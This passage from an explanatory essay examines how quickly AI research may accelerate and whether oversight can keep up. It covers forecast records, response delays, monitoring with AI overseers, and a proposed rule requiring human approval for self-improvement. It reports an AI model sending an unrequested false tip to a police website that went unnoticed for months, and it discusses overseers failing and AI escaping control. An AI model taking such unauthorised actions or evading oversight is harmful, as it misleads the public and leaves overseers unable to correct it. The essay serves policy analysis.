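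Both statements could be true. AI might be contributing more to each gain while other sources of progress contribute less, which would leave the overall rate steady. Kavukcuoglu may also have had newer results in mind. Google's first threshold applies only if progress has become substantially faster, and Google hasn't said what counts as substantially faster, so outsiders can't tell from these statements how close the company is to it.

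### The record of forecasts

A company that can't wait for the trend to become clear has to rely on forecasts. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of prediction, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

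Some forecasts were much too low. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count they had reached $100 billion by July. Todd, who was more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath by the end of the year, but they reached 94% by September.

Forecasts of the pace of AI research itself were too low, as were forecasts of revenue and benchmark scores. Mowshowitz recalls that Ryan Greenblatt, of Redwood Research, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration.

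A company could correct for this by adding a margin to its forecasts, but 18 months is a short record, and the errors could change direction if progress slowed. The record also suggests that company insiders may make the best forecasts. They have the private data, but they also have the strongest commercial reasons to continue, and outsiders can't check their work.

### Could people respond in time?

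Even at today's pace of AI research, a company can take months to respond to a small incident. In July 2026, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The tip ended up as spam, but Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to Fortune's October 2026 article *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip...*. Anthropic disclosed this and other unintended actions in October and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

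One incident can't show how quickly Anthropic would notice something more serious. It does show that a company can miss an action that its own model has taken on a public website, which should be easier to notice than a hidden flaw in a successor. Like the programmers' pause button in the omnipotence test, a threshold that people must notice and act on fails if the system changes faster than they react. The table shows how much progress, measured at the old pace, would take place during several real delays:

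| Delay | At twice the old pace | At ten times | At a hundred times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days, the maximum age of the information in an Anthropic risk report | 2 months | 10 months | 8 years |
| About two months, for the false tip | 4 months | 20 months | 17 years |
| Eleven weeks, for METR's assessment | 5 months | 2 years | 21 years |
| Six months, the longest gap between Anthropic's regular risk reports | 1 year | 5 years | 50 years |

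These delays are uncomfortable but probably manageable at twice the old pace, but at ten times that pace they are longer than most generations of AI models have lasted so far. METR found no evidence of a bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, although it isn't confident of this. Anthropic also removed the analysis of the individual bottlenecks from the public version.

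Anthropic's main answer is a plan to record all critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats and suspicious behaviour by people or models. This monitoring could cut a two-month delay to minutes. But the company would then depend on an AI overseer to recognise bad behaviour in a more capable system, and experiments have revealed weaknesses in such overseers.

Another promised safeguard was at least partly ready before Anthropic declared the threshold met. According to the company's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, on 6 October it finished an automated system for finding weaknesses in its own protections, almost three months ahead of its target and five weeks before the declaration. Anthropic tested the system on its safeguards against biological weapons, so this is useful evidence that a company can prepare in time for misuse by people, but not that it can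 do so for an AI that escapes control.

Research continued after the threshold was met. Zinner reports that Anthropic is still evaluating the implications. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in September for the whole industry to improve its models more slowly. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported the call, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed with it.

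### Human approval for every improvement

A rule can also apply without any estimate of how fast AI research is moving. In March 2024, scientists from China and Western countries met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings on the most severe risks from AI. They declared in a statement that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself, or build new systems of similar or greater ability, without explicit human approval and assistance. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science.

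Like the improvements counter, this rule works no matter how quickly one change follows another, but it protects less well against large or numerous changes. People can approve a change without understanding it, and Anthropic warns that as AI takes over its research, the company may lose track of processes that no group of people can follow.

Within a company, computers could enforce the rule. The systems that train models or install new agent code would accept a request only with a digital signature from an authorised person, and the AI would have no access to the signing keys. To enforce it across companies, the Beijing statement calls on governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability. It also proposes making access to global markets depend on meeting common standards, with international audits. A large training run would be much easier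 for inspectors to find than an agent that edits its own instructions on an ordinary server.

The amount of review work depends on what counts as an improvement. If only a new generation of model counts, a company needs a few approvals a year, but its agents can rewrite their own tools without approval between generations. If every change to the code behind its AI counts, a company making 5,000 changes a day would need about 100 full-time reviewers, assuming each review takes ten minutes, and ten times as many changes would require about 1,000.

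As with the self-suspending system, waiting costs more as research speeds up. Suppose people need four weeks to examine and approve each generation:

| Time to develop a generation | Share of the whole cycle spent waiting |
|---|---|
| 20 weeks | 17% |
| 4 weeks | 50% |
| 1 day | 97% |

The rule is therefore easiest to follow now, while people still take part in nearly every important step. Later, following it would mean giving up most of the speed a company could otherwise reach. Under a threshold, a company gives up little until the threshold is reached, but it has less time to respond as research accelerates.

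Anthropic may also be moving towards human approval. UA.News' *Anthropic may near AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company doesn't currently expect Claude to be able to design and build the next generations of leading models safely without meaningful human oversight. It is considering a policy change to keep people in control of that work. A company that did this alone would still lose time to rivals that didn't. The Decoder reports that Anthropic wants the world to be able to slow or temporarily pause the development of leading models in a way that others can verify. With such verification, each company could check that its rivals were waiting for approval too.
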